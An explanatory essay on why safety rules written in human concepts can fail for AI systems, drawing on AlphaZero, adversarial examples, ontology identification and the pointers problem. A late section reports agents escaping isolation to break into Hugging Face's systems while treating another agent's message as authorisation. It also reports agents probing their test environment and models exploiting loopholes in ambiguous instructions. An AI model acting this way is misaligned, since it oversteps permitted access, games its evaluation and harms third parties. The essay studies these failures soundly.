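In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would drive it away with a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had moved it to directly. The detour helped because the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two afterwards.

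Another concept was that space and active pieces matter more than extra material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the concept's puzzles before the training, but missed the right move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player hadn't learned the concept.

The study had no control group of players who practised on unrelated positions, so the players may have improved because the final puzzles were easier or because they had learned to imitate AlphaZero's general style. Training the student network on random positions helped to rule out imitation in the network's case. Because the researchers selected concepts that a network could learn, the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

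The new concepts often combined familiar ideas, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, in ways that break the usual principles of good play. Schut and colleagues suggest that this reflects differences in purposes and limits between AlphaZero and human players. Human players get tired and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position to finish sooner. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself, with no reward for winning quickly.

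### Patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples are evidence that image classifiers use patterns people can't see unaided. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the photograph looked unchanged to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often change real evidence of what an image shows, which people don't notice. Before that paper, researchers had mostly treated such errors as malfunctions.

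Evidence can be reliable but invisible to people, and also easy to reverse. Suppose each photograph has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean brightness of each pixel is 0.02 higher than normal in photographs of cats and 0.02 lower in photographs of dogs. A person wouldn't notice the difference, but the average of all 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that checks whether this average is high or low will be right about 98% of the time. If someone darkens every pixel in the cat photographs by 0.04, the classifier will label about 98% of them as dogs.

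Ilyas and colleagues gave a precise definition of such features. Let the label y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of a feature in image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0,

where E means the average over all images. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging alteration δ from some permitted set:

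E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0.

In the invented example, the first average is about 0.89. The second is about −0.89 if the permitted alterations include changing every pixel by 0.04. Average brightness is therefore a useful but non-robust feature.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

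| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with each new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 43.7% means the classifier had learned something useful that people couldn't see in the images.

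Ilyas and colleagues also reported two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that some visible evidence leaked into the randomly labelled set, though it accounted for only a little of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use these features, so the features can't explain every adversarial example.

Different networks seem to pick up the same patterns, ones that people don't perceive. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a sixth network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the sixth network.

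These patterns may not completely escape human perception. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues fooled people with altered images when the viewers had little time to look. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense but that classifiers labelled confidently. People asked to choose the label a machine would give did better than chance on most of the images. But many of these images were not slightly altered photographs, so the result doesn't show that people can see the features in Ilyas and colleagues' training set.

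### Real features or artefacts?

A pattern can help a classifier without belonging to the objects in the photographs. Buckner distinguishes signal and noise from artefacts, which are useful patterns that come partly from the method of observation. A lens flare helps predict where the light source is, but its shape depends on the lens. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through a forest reliably caused a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else in the country. The jagged arc in Buckner's vision therefore perfectly predicted being in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

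A lens flare in a photograph is a real pattern by Dennett's test, because describing the flare takes less space than listing its pixels. Buckner instead asks whether the pattern belongs to the scene or to the camera.

Some features that look like artefacts to people could be real. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. A biologist who couldn't detect these contrasts might never understand why a mating display works.

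Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald found so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours green, because noticing green things helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that Quine's answer gives people a reason to trust their own categories, but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless for prediction.

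Buckner suggests separating real features from artefacts by testing whether very different methods find the same feature. Ilyas and colleagues' network designs agreed with one another, which is some evidence of this kind, though all of them might share a flaw.

A stronger test is to change the feature and see whether the predicted outcome changes too. Treating the migraine changes nothing in the forest. But suppose a network predicts how a protein will fold from a complicated pattern spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could alter the pattern and get the fold they wanted, the pattern would probably be real. AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein folds, beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. Buckner speculates that such systems rely on patterns like these, but does not test the idea.

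More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributed adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a network with two dimensions can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of any feature then lowers the reading for each of the others by half a unit. If such interference is the main cause, many adversarial examples may reflect overlap between features rather than concepts that people lack. But this explanation also has to account for the 43.7% result.

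If the invisible patterns are real, people can still use them. In the invented example, anyone with a light meter and enough patience could sort cats from dogs. For real photographs, people can use the classifier to detect the patterns.

### Concepts that nobody could grasp

Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. They begin by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number that people can describe.

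At any point in its calculation, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. Pierucci and colleagues treat a property as a set of possible states. With three possible states there are 2³, or eight, properties, because each state can be in the set or out of it. If the numbers can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states.

There are also infinitely many possible descriptions in words, symbols or code, but each is finite, so somebody could in principle put them in a numbered list, shortest first. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can cover every property. We can match each property on the list with a different state, then define a new property that holds in state n exactly when property n doesn't. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so some properties have no description.

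Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. A person could therefore describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list would usually be far too long to use. A 20-bit state has about a million possible values, and most of its properties take about a million bits to describe, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties. A network layer with 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states.

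Pierucci and colleagues accept that their counting argument doesn't show that any trained model uses an indescribable property. Most of the properties they count are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to a model. Similarly, most real numbers have no finite description, but the numbers people use for things like bank balances all do.

Every distinction that a trained model uses has a finite description, because the model is a finite file. The file, the code that runs it and directions to the relevant part of the calculation together describe the distinction. For a model with 72 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the file is about 1.2 trillion bits long, and no person could read and understand it. We can't determine by counting whether there is a much shorter description that people could understand.

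Pierucci and colleagues also propose tests for a candidate xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, in many contexts.
- Changing it has a specific effect on the model's behaviour that random changes of the same size don't have.
- Attempts to label it in human terms give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

The effect might look pointless to people. For instance, strengthening the structure might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". Researchers who search through enough structures and effects will find some striking matches by chance, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend looking for candidate matches in one dataset and testing them on another.

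The test based on labels is the least convincing, because a concept can lack a label just because nobody has needed one. The grandmasters received no names for AlphaZero's concepts, but they seem to have partly learned some of them from four examples each. A candidate concept could also be new to people without being beyond them, so researchers should try to teach it before concluding that people can't learn it. If the attempt fails, the reason might only be that they chose poor examples.

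Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the idea with hypothetical cases. One is a feature that responds to all three of the following: a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might describe all three as overturned expectations, but the model's grouping could be more precise. Another is the midpoint between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. These representations are lists of numbers, and any two of them have a midpoint, so this one would matter only if the model used it.

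The way researchers search may partly explain why there are so few confirmed cases. To find a model's representation of refusal, for example, a researcher collects replies that refuse a request and replies that don't, then looks for what separates them inside the network. This procedure can only find distinctions that someone thought to label. Some methods don't need labels, but researchers usually judge the results by whether people can name the concepts found. Familiar concepts therefore dominate the published findings, whatever else models contain. Pierucci and colleagues also expect models trained on human writing to share many of our concepts, so although this bias is a reason to search differently, it isn't evidence that models have many concepts people lack.

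### Activity that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how much of a language model's internal activity the model can readily express in words. It mainly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They started with the effect of small changes in activity on what the model will later write. If h is the activity at one layer and h_final is the activity from which the model produces its next word, they calculated

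J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The average covers the current and later positions in 1,000 texts. From J, the researchers derived a direction in the model's activity for every token in its vocabulary. Moving the activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They use the term J-space for activity that is a sum of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

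In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to "tell me about" individual concepts and recorded its representation of each one. Typically, only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation lay inside the J-space.

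The small part inside had far more influence on what the model reported. Swapping one concept's inside part for another's put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside.

But the 93% comes from concepts that Gurnee and colleagues could name and ask about, so it doesn't measure concepts that people lack. Much of a model's representation of a familiar concept can lie outside the J-space, and the concept can even affect the model's answer without entering the J-space at all. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it chose a suitable verb, but "past" never appeared among the active directions. It did appear when the researchers asked the model when the story took place.

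In its basic form, the method also misses some concepts that people can easily name, such as "informed consent", because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds in a summary of the work that the model doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. This suggests that the model's harder reasoning relies heavily on concepts that have words. However, the method looks only for directions that match words in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss any concept that no word fits.

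## How can a safety rule in human terms fail?

A system can violate a safety rule in human terms without any wish to break it. This can happen in three ways:

- Lost reference: the system's model contains nothing that plainly answers to the rule's words.
- Several readings: the system has learned a concept that agrees with the intended one on every training case but differs from it on new cases.
- Finer search: the rule permits a harmful option that its authors couldn't tell apart from the harmless ones, and the system finds it.

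A system can also understand a rule and break it anyway. From outside, this can look much the same as failing to understand the rule, which makes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 hard to explain.

### A diamond maker whose physics changes

*Diamond maximizer* (2015) describes an imaginary agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose this goal because the amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, namely the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. He also gave the agent vast computing power. If it is still hard to give the agent this goal, then the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is difficult to give an AI system the right goal.

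Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, shows how the goal could fail. In its example, programmers know about atoms but not what atoms contain. Their agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers tell the agent to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

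The agent then sees the results of experiments in quantum physics, which none of its hypotheses describes directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the results is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer. It isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would no longer care about the carbon around it.

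Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics doesn't solve the problem. Suppose its goal finds no type-6 objects in any quantum universe, so it gives all of them the same utility, c. The expected utility of an action a is then

P(quantum) × c + P(atomic) × E[diamonds | a, atomic].

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second can affect the agent's choice. The agent will act as if indivisible atoms exist, even if it thinks the odds against them are a trillion to one.

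A prohibition can also stop referring to anything. If the programmers had written "never destroy a diamond", and nothing in the agent's new model counted as a diamond, then no action would count as destroying one. The agent could crush any diamond without breaking the rule as it understood it.

A person who learned nuclear physics would simply conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, which don't change when its model does. But an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

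### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to translate an agent's goals automatically from an old model of the world to a new one. His method matches each new state with one or more old states, using probabilities where the match is uncertain, and the agent values the new state according to those matches. The method looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. It uses only the states' behavior, not their names.

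De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation in ten runs of de Blanc's program was:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
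|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent should therefore stand at place 5, as most people would expect.

The same translation gives no clear answer for some other rules. Suppose the agent must stay in the left half of the corridor, which means places 1 and 2 in the old model. In the new model, about half of place 3 is inside the permitted area. The people who wrote the rule never considered a middle place, because their model didn't have one, so someone has to decide whether the agent may stand there.

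De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also needs both models written out in full, which nobody can do for a modern neural network.

Critics doubt that the diamond example is very relevant to real AI systems. One commenter on the Arbital article called the problem an artefact of the example, because nobody expects to write out a model of the world by hand and mark the valuable parts. An agent that learns from experience what "carbon" or "programmer" refers to can update that belief when it learns new physics. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also doubted that making diamonds was much easier than the problem researchers really care about.

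The criticism is persuasive for diamonds. Many separate observations reveal carbon, and they still did after chemists learned about protons, so carbon may be close to a natural latent. But a rule about diamonds could fail even if the agent discovered no new physics. Arbital points out that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found out what lay beneath quarks. If programmers had attached the rule to a particular part of the old representation, the rule might stop working even though the agent still knew what diamonds were.

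### The pointers problem

Some words turn out to refer to nothing because the people who used them were wrong about the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI system should do to help.

Wentworth uses ghosts to illustrate a difficulty that also affects ordinary values. People value things in their own models of the world, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, since nobody observes another person's happiness directly.

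People's values can't be about raw physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They can't be about people's own sensory inputs either, because someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile. People even value the happiness of strangers they will never learn anything about.

The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI system that used the person's own model would know what the variables meant, but would inherit the person's mistakes. A better model might have no variables that matched the person's. A rule against "harm" raises the same problem, because "harm" names a latent variable in the model of whoever wrote the rule.

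Wentworth doesn't think every pointer fails. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and we can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern. In later work on natural latents, he and Lorell try to say when concepts in two different models must match.

### When two concepts fit every example

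Training examples may not distinguish the intended concept from another one. Suppose a company trains an AI system to maintain its computers and tells it to do nothing out of scope. During training, the company's access controls block every computer that isn't part of the task. The system could then interpret "in scope" as either "part of the task" or "not blocked by access controls."

| Case | Part of the task? | Do the controls allow access? | If scope means the task | If scope means what the controls allow |
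|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes | In scope | In scope |
| Training | No | No | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| New | No | Yes | Out of scope | In scope |

The two readings differ only when someone forgets to lock a computer, which never happened in training.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help. If A and B are the two readings and D is the training data, then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

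The last factor is 1, because both readings fit the data equally well. A million such examples would leave the odds unchanged, so the system's inductive bias determines which reading it learns.

Varied training cases are more useful, though they can still miss a rare difference. If two readings disagree in a share d of situations, then n randomly chosen cases all fail to reveal the disagreement with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For 1,000 cases, this gives:

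| Share of situations where the readings disagree | Chance that 1,000 cases never reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Even a disagreement in only 0.01% of situations would arise about 100 times a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day. This calculation assumes that new situations resemble the training cases. If the system moves to a different kind of work, the disagreement could become common.

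*The Pointers Problem* gives a darker example. An AI system tries to learn what someone wants by asking him to rank possible worlds from pictures. He ranks worlds low when he notices mass graves, which he sees mostly in pictures of news reports. In other worlds, a genocide takes place but no picture shows it, so he ranks those worlds as highly as peaceful ones. His rankings therefore fit an objection to seeing mass killing in the news better than an objection to the killing itself. A system that learned from these rankings might try to keep the killing out of the news.

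In this case, the training data favour the wrong concept, because the person could judge only what he saw. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour may not show which concept is right. Someone who cares about everybody's happiness and someone who cares only about the people they can affect will make the same choices, since neither can do anything for the rest. An AI system that learned from those choices might be able to affect many more people, and the two concerns would then lead to different actions.

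New knowledge can also split a concept that once seemed to have a single meaning. Arbital compares asking whether carbon-14 is really carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee is really a person. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but he could specify that only because he already knew about neutrons.

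"Person" is a harder case. Suppose that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but can't use language with recursive grammar. A definition based on planning and empathy includes them, while one based on that kind of language excludes them. Under both definitions, a typical adult is a person and a rock is not. Choosing between them means deciding how much chimpanzees matter, so an AI system that updated its definition of "person" would be making a moral decision, whether or not anyone had asked it to.

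### A thousand permitted options

A rule can fail even if it is clear what its words refer to and everyone agrees on what they mean. Suppose a delivery firm uses an AI agent to write schedules that deliver as many parcels as possible, under the rule that every driver must have eight hours off between shifts. A thousand schedules satisfy the rule, and the managers consider them all acceptable. The one that delivers the most parcels does so by starting a driver's shifts at a different time each day, so that he can never sleep properly.

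An agent that examines ten of the 1,000 schedules at random and picks the best has a 1% chance of finding the harmful one. An agent that examines all 1,000 always finds and picks it. Both agents obey the rule, and their only goal is to deliver parcels. The second causes harm every time because it can search more schedules.

Tests on the weaker agent could easily miss the problem. If the firm ran 20 independent trials with the agent that examines ten schedules, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no harm. It might then replace that agent with the more capable one, keep the same rule, and get the harmful schedule on the first day.

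The result depends on the harmful schedule also being the most rewarding. If another schedule delivers slightly more parcels, or if harm is unrelated to reward, the chance that the agent chooses the harmful schedule changes a great deal.

| Schedules examined | Harmful one is best | Harmful one is second best | Harmful one has a random rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
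| 100 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

If the harmful schedule is second best, the agent chooses it only when it finds that schedule and misses the best one. An agent that searches half the schedules is then far more likely to choose it than one that searches them all. If harm is unrelated to reward, searching more doesn't change the risk.

But harm and reward will often go together. The firm counts parcels but not sleep, so a schedule that cuts into a driver's sleep can use the time to deliver more parcels. People who write a rule will also forbid the harmful options they notice, which leaves the ones they miss. This gives some reason to worry about the first column, but it doesn't prove that the best permitted option is usually harmful.

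The managers could forbid the harmful schedule if they could identify it. But their rule only separates permitted schedules from forbidden ones, and singling out one of 1,000 permitted schedules takes about 10 more bits of information. Real plans have far more variants. One with 100 independent yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰, so nobody could check them all. A capable agent couldn't either, but it could start with a good plan and keep changing it in whatever way increased its reward.

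The agent could instead describe its planned action and ask people to judge it. *The Pointers Problem* explains why that may not be enough. People may lack the processing power to predict all the action's effects, or their model of the world may be wrong. The action may not even fit into their model, just as genetic engineering might not have fit into the model of a thinker before modern science. The managers would understand the problem with the driver's schedule if someone pointed it out, but an agent with concepts that people lack could choose between options that no description in familiar terms would distinguish.

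### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to do this; they were trying to do well on the test, which included tasks that may have been impossible.

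In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pointed out that the agents kept one rule while breaking others. They did not manipulate people to gain access or information ("social engineering"), but they did act outside the scope of their task, contrary to the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere in training.

OpenAI reports that while the group continued breaking into Hugging Face, one agent suggested sending a polite email to the owner of some data to ask for access. It raised an ethical concern about its own proposal and invited the other agents to veto it. Another agent told it not to write to the owner without explicit consent, because that would amount to social engineering.

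One explanation is that the agents had a different concept of scope. They might have thought anything was in scope if it helped them complete the task. Early reports were compatible with this. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'", and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents also had an unusual idea of who could give permission. OpenAI describes one that paused after recognising that its task didn't allow it to harm real systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Most people would not think a colleague can authorise a break-in at another company.

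The other explanation is that the agents shared the ordinary concept of scope, but training had given them a stronger tendency to complete the task. Much of the later evidence supports this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would be broadly useful and because they tended to help their peers.

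OpenAI quotes similar reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, but continued because of the goal. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A single internal research model carried out most of the attack. If the agents that refused were copies of this model, they had the same parameters as those that joined in, so the model must have been able to apply the ordinary concept.

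Two further findings suggest the same thing. During a training run that contributed to this model, attempts to cheat by probing the testing environment became more common, and training then reinforced them. After the incident, OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its propensity to break into systems during the test more than 100-fold. The software and instructions don't change a model's parameters, so they probably didn't teach it a new concept of scope. But they might have stated the limits more clearly or made the attack harder.

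Pachocki attributes such failures to poor generalisation. Developers often evaluate a model's actions during training and reward those consistent with a set of written principles. He thinks this works well in the average case but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. His view is compatible with either explanation, since a model might not have learned what "out of scope" means in a new situation, or it might recognise that an action is out of scope but have learned to hold back only in familiar settings.

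He also warns that enough training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend apparently good reasoning until it supports whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model, but doesn't say it happened here. If it can happen, though, the two explanations are hard to separate. An agent might start with the ordinary concept of authorisation, then, under pressure to finish its task, stretch it to cover a message from another agent.

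On balance, the evidence suggests that the agents shared the human concept and overrode it, at least those that wrote down their objections. But this evidence is mainly the agents' written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to why they acted. A model could write "unauthorized" because people use that word in such situations, while some other concept determined what it did. Pachocki says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of evidence, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

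Neither explanation fully accounts for why the agents kept following the rule against manipulating people. Manipulation might be easier to recognise than a breach of scope, since scope depends on the task and on who has given permission. Or training might have rewarded technical shortcuts while giving the agents little to gain from deceiving people. To decide between these two possibilities, researchers would have to compare the agents' behaviour on tasks where both kinds of violation were equally useful.

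Finer search also played a part. OpenAI had tested the controls meant to isolate the agents, but the agents found weaknesses it didn't know about. The agents that drove the incident reasoned at very great length, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more. A less persistent agent with the same goals might have given up before it found a way out. The incident differs from the example of the thousand schedules, where the agent stays within the rule, because many of OpenAI's agents realised that they had gone beyond theirs.

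### Knowing a concept and being moved by it

The strongest objection to the worry about concepts is that language models have already learned what the words mean. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they reproduce many human categories. If asked whether breaking into another company's computers is out of scope, a capable model will answer yes. On this view, the difficulty is getting a model to act on that answer, and looking for alien concepts is a distraction.

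Experiments on loopholes support the objection. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. Some instructions relied on what a speaker implies without saying. For example, asking an assistant to delete "some" of the files implies that it should keep the rest, although deleting them all would still obey the literal words.

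Closed models and the stronger open ones could identify such ambiguities and use them to pursue their own goal. The models that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict. They recognised more than one reading and chose the one that suited them, so they had not misunderstood the user. Choi and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole requires a sophisticated grasp of what people mean.

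If the objection is right, lost reference is also much less of a problem. A model that can predict how people would answer "Is this harm?" has a way to translate the word "harm", however strange the rest of its ontology is, even if it represents the world as quantum fields.

A system that applies a concept correctly where people can judge may still misapply it where they can't. Suppose a factory releases a poison that nobody can detect and that causes disease 30 years later. People shown the factory and asked whether it is harming anyone will say no, and so will a model that predicts their answers perfectly. "Harm" and "what people would call harm" agree whenever people have the relevant facts, so training on those cases can't show which of the two a model has learned.

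In other cases, there may be no human answer to predict. A doctor in the thirteenth century couldn't have said whether changing an embryo's genes harms the child, because he had no concept of a gene. Someone could explain genetics to him first, but his answer might then depend on the explanation. A system with much greater capacity than ours might often have to choose between actions that we similarly lack the concepts to judge.

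Making a model care about harm raises the same problem of several readings, because the model has to care about something in particular. A capable model might know what harm is, what people call harm, and what its developers punish. These usually coincide during training, so the model could learn to avoid any one of them, even though it understands all three and can explain the differences.

This reply doesn't show that a model will go wrong in unfamiliar cases. People also have to extend their concepts to new situations, and they often agree about the result. A model that learned from their writing might extend concepts in a similar way, especially if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and there are only a few sensible ways to do it. The two sides disagree about which concepts a model will tend to learn and act on when several fit the training cases.

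The Hugging Face incident can't settle that disagreement, because anyone could see that breaking into another company's systems was out of scope, and many of the agents saw it too. The incident is good evidence that knowing a rule isn't enough to make a system follow it, but little evidence of how a well-motivated system would apply the rule where no person could judge. Experiments on such cases are difficult because researchers can't mark a model's answer right or wrong unless they have some way to find out whether harm has occurred other than noticing it unaided.

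## What could make such rules hold?

A rule can lose its meaning when a system's model of the world changes, so one proposal is to translate the rule into the terms of the new model. Other proposals are to have people keep checking how the system applies the rule, or to train the system to handle unforeseen cases as the rule's writers would have wanted.

### Translating the rule

When the agent in de Blanc's four-place corridor discovers a fifth place, it carries its goal of standing at the right end into the new model with a map φ. Here φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s matches the old state o. If U(o) is the value of an old state, the value of a new one is

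U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o), summed over all old states o.

Since only the right end had any value in the old model, the new right end gets a value of 1 and the other four places get 0.

To find φ, de Blanc's program also searches for a second map, from the old model back to the new one. It tests the pair by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of a step left or right there, and translating the result back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The program runs the same test in the other direction, checks what the agent would see in each state, and adjusts both maps to make the total disagreement as small as it can.

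Translating a place from the old model into the new one and back returns the same place at least 85% of the time. The reverse trip is less reliable. The middle place of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and more often as one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable in this direction because the old model has only four places to represent the new model's five.

A good translation can still produce a bad rule. The formula for U₁ gives the same value to all new states that match the same old state. Suppose a hospital robot's old model has the state "patient asleep", and its new model separates natural sleep from a sedative overdose. If both match "asleep", the robot will value them equally. The translation has preserved the old goal exactly, including its lack of a distinction between sleep and overdose, and a system that searches more options is more likely to find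 one that exploits this omission.

The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, so it doesn't cover a robot that gets a new camera. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes, since anyone building an agent to serve human values would want to know how people do this.

### Concepts that any good model contains

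A rule would need less translation if its key words named things that every good model must determine. According to the natural latents theorem, a concept is one of these things if separate parts of the world each reveal it and it explains everything those parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the guarantee still holds under small departures from these conditions, but it weakens quickly as the departures grow.

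Suppose that half of all cases have some property, and that two separate records each show whether a case has it but are each wrong a fraction e of the time. Suppose also that another agent's latent variables explain everything the two records have in common. Then, by Wentworth and Lorell's bound, someone who knows those variables has at most 2h(e) bits of uncertainty about the property, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

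| How often each record is wrong | Most uncertainty that could remain, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.57 |
| 11% | 1.00 |

Someone who knew nothing about the case would have 1 bit of uncertainty, so at 11% the bound guarantees nothing. The concept might still translate well, because the bound is loose, but whoever wrote the rule couldn't rely on that.

Some legal terms probably do well by this standard because institutions keep several records of the same fact. A land register, a deed and a bank's mortgage file will usually agree about who owns a house. "Dead" would once have seemed an even better candidate, since a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity used to stop within minutes of each other. But a mechanical ventilator can keep a patient breathing, and the heart beating, after the brain has permanently stopped working. In 1968, a committee at Harvard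 Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. A system trained only on older hospital records could not have learned which of these signs mattered.

*Reward splintering for AI design* argues that most descriptive labels, including "happiness" and "human being", describe collections of correlated features rather than fundamental concepts. If so, many of the words in safety rules will apply clearly in ordinary cases but not in new ones.

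*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that no single utility function could capture all the mechanisms organisms use to judge what is good or bad for them, because these mechanisms evolved at different times, respond to different aspects of a situation and become active in different contexts. The argument rests on biological reasoning rather than measurement, and it applies to complete systems of values. A rule against taking organs from living patients needs only one boundary, which can be clear even if human values as a whole are not. The argument applies more strongly to "harm", because what counts as harm depends on nearly everything that can be bad for someone.

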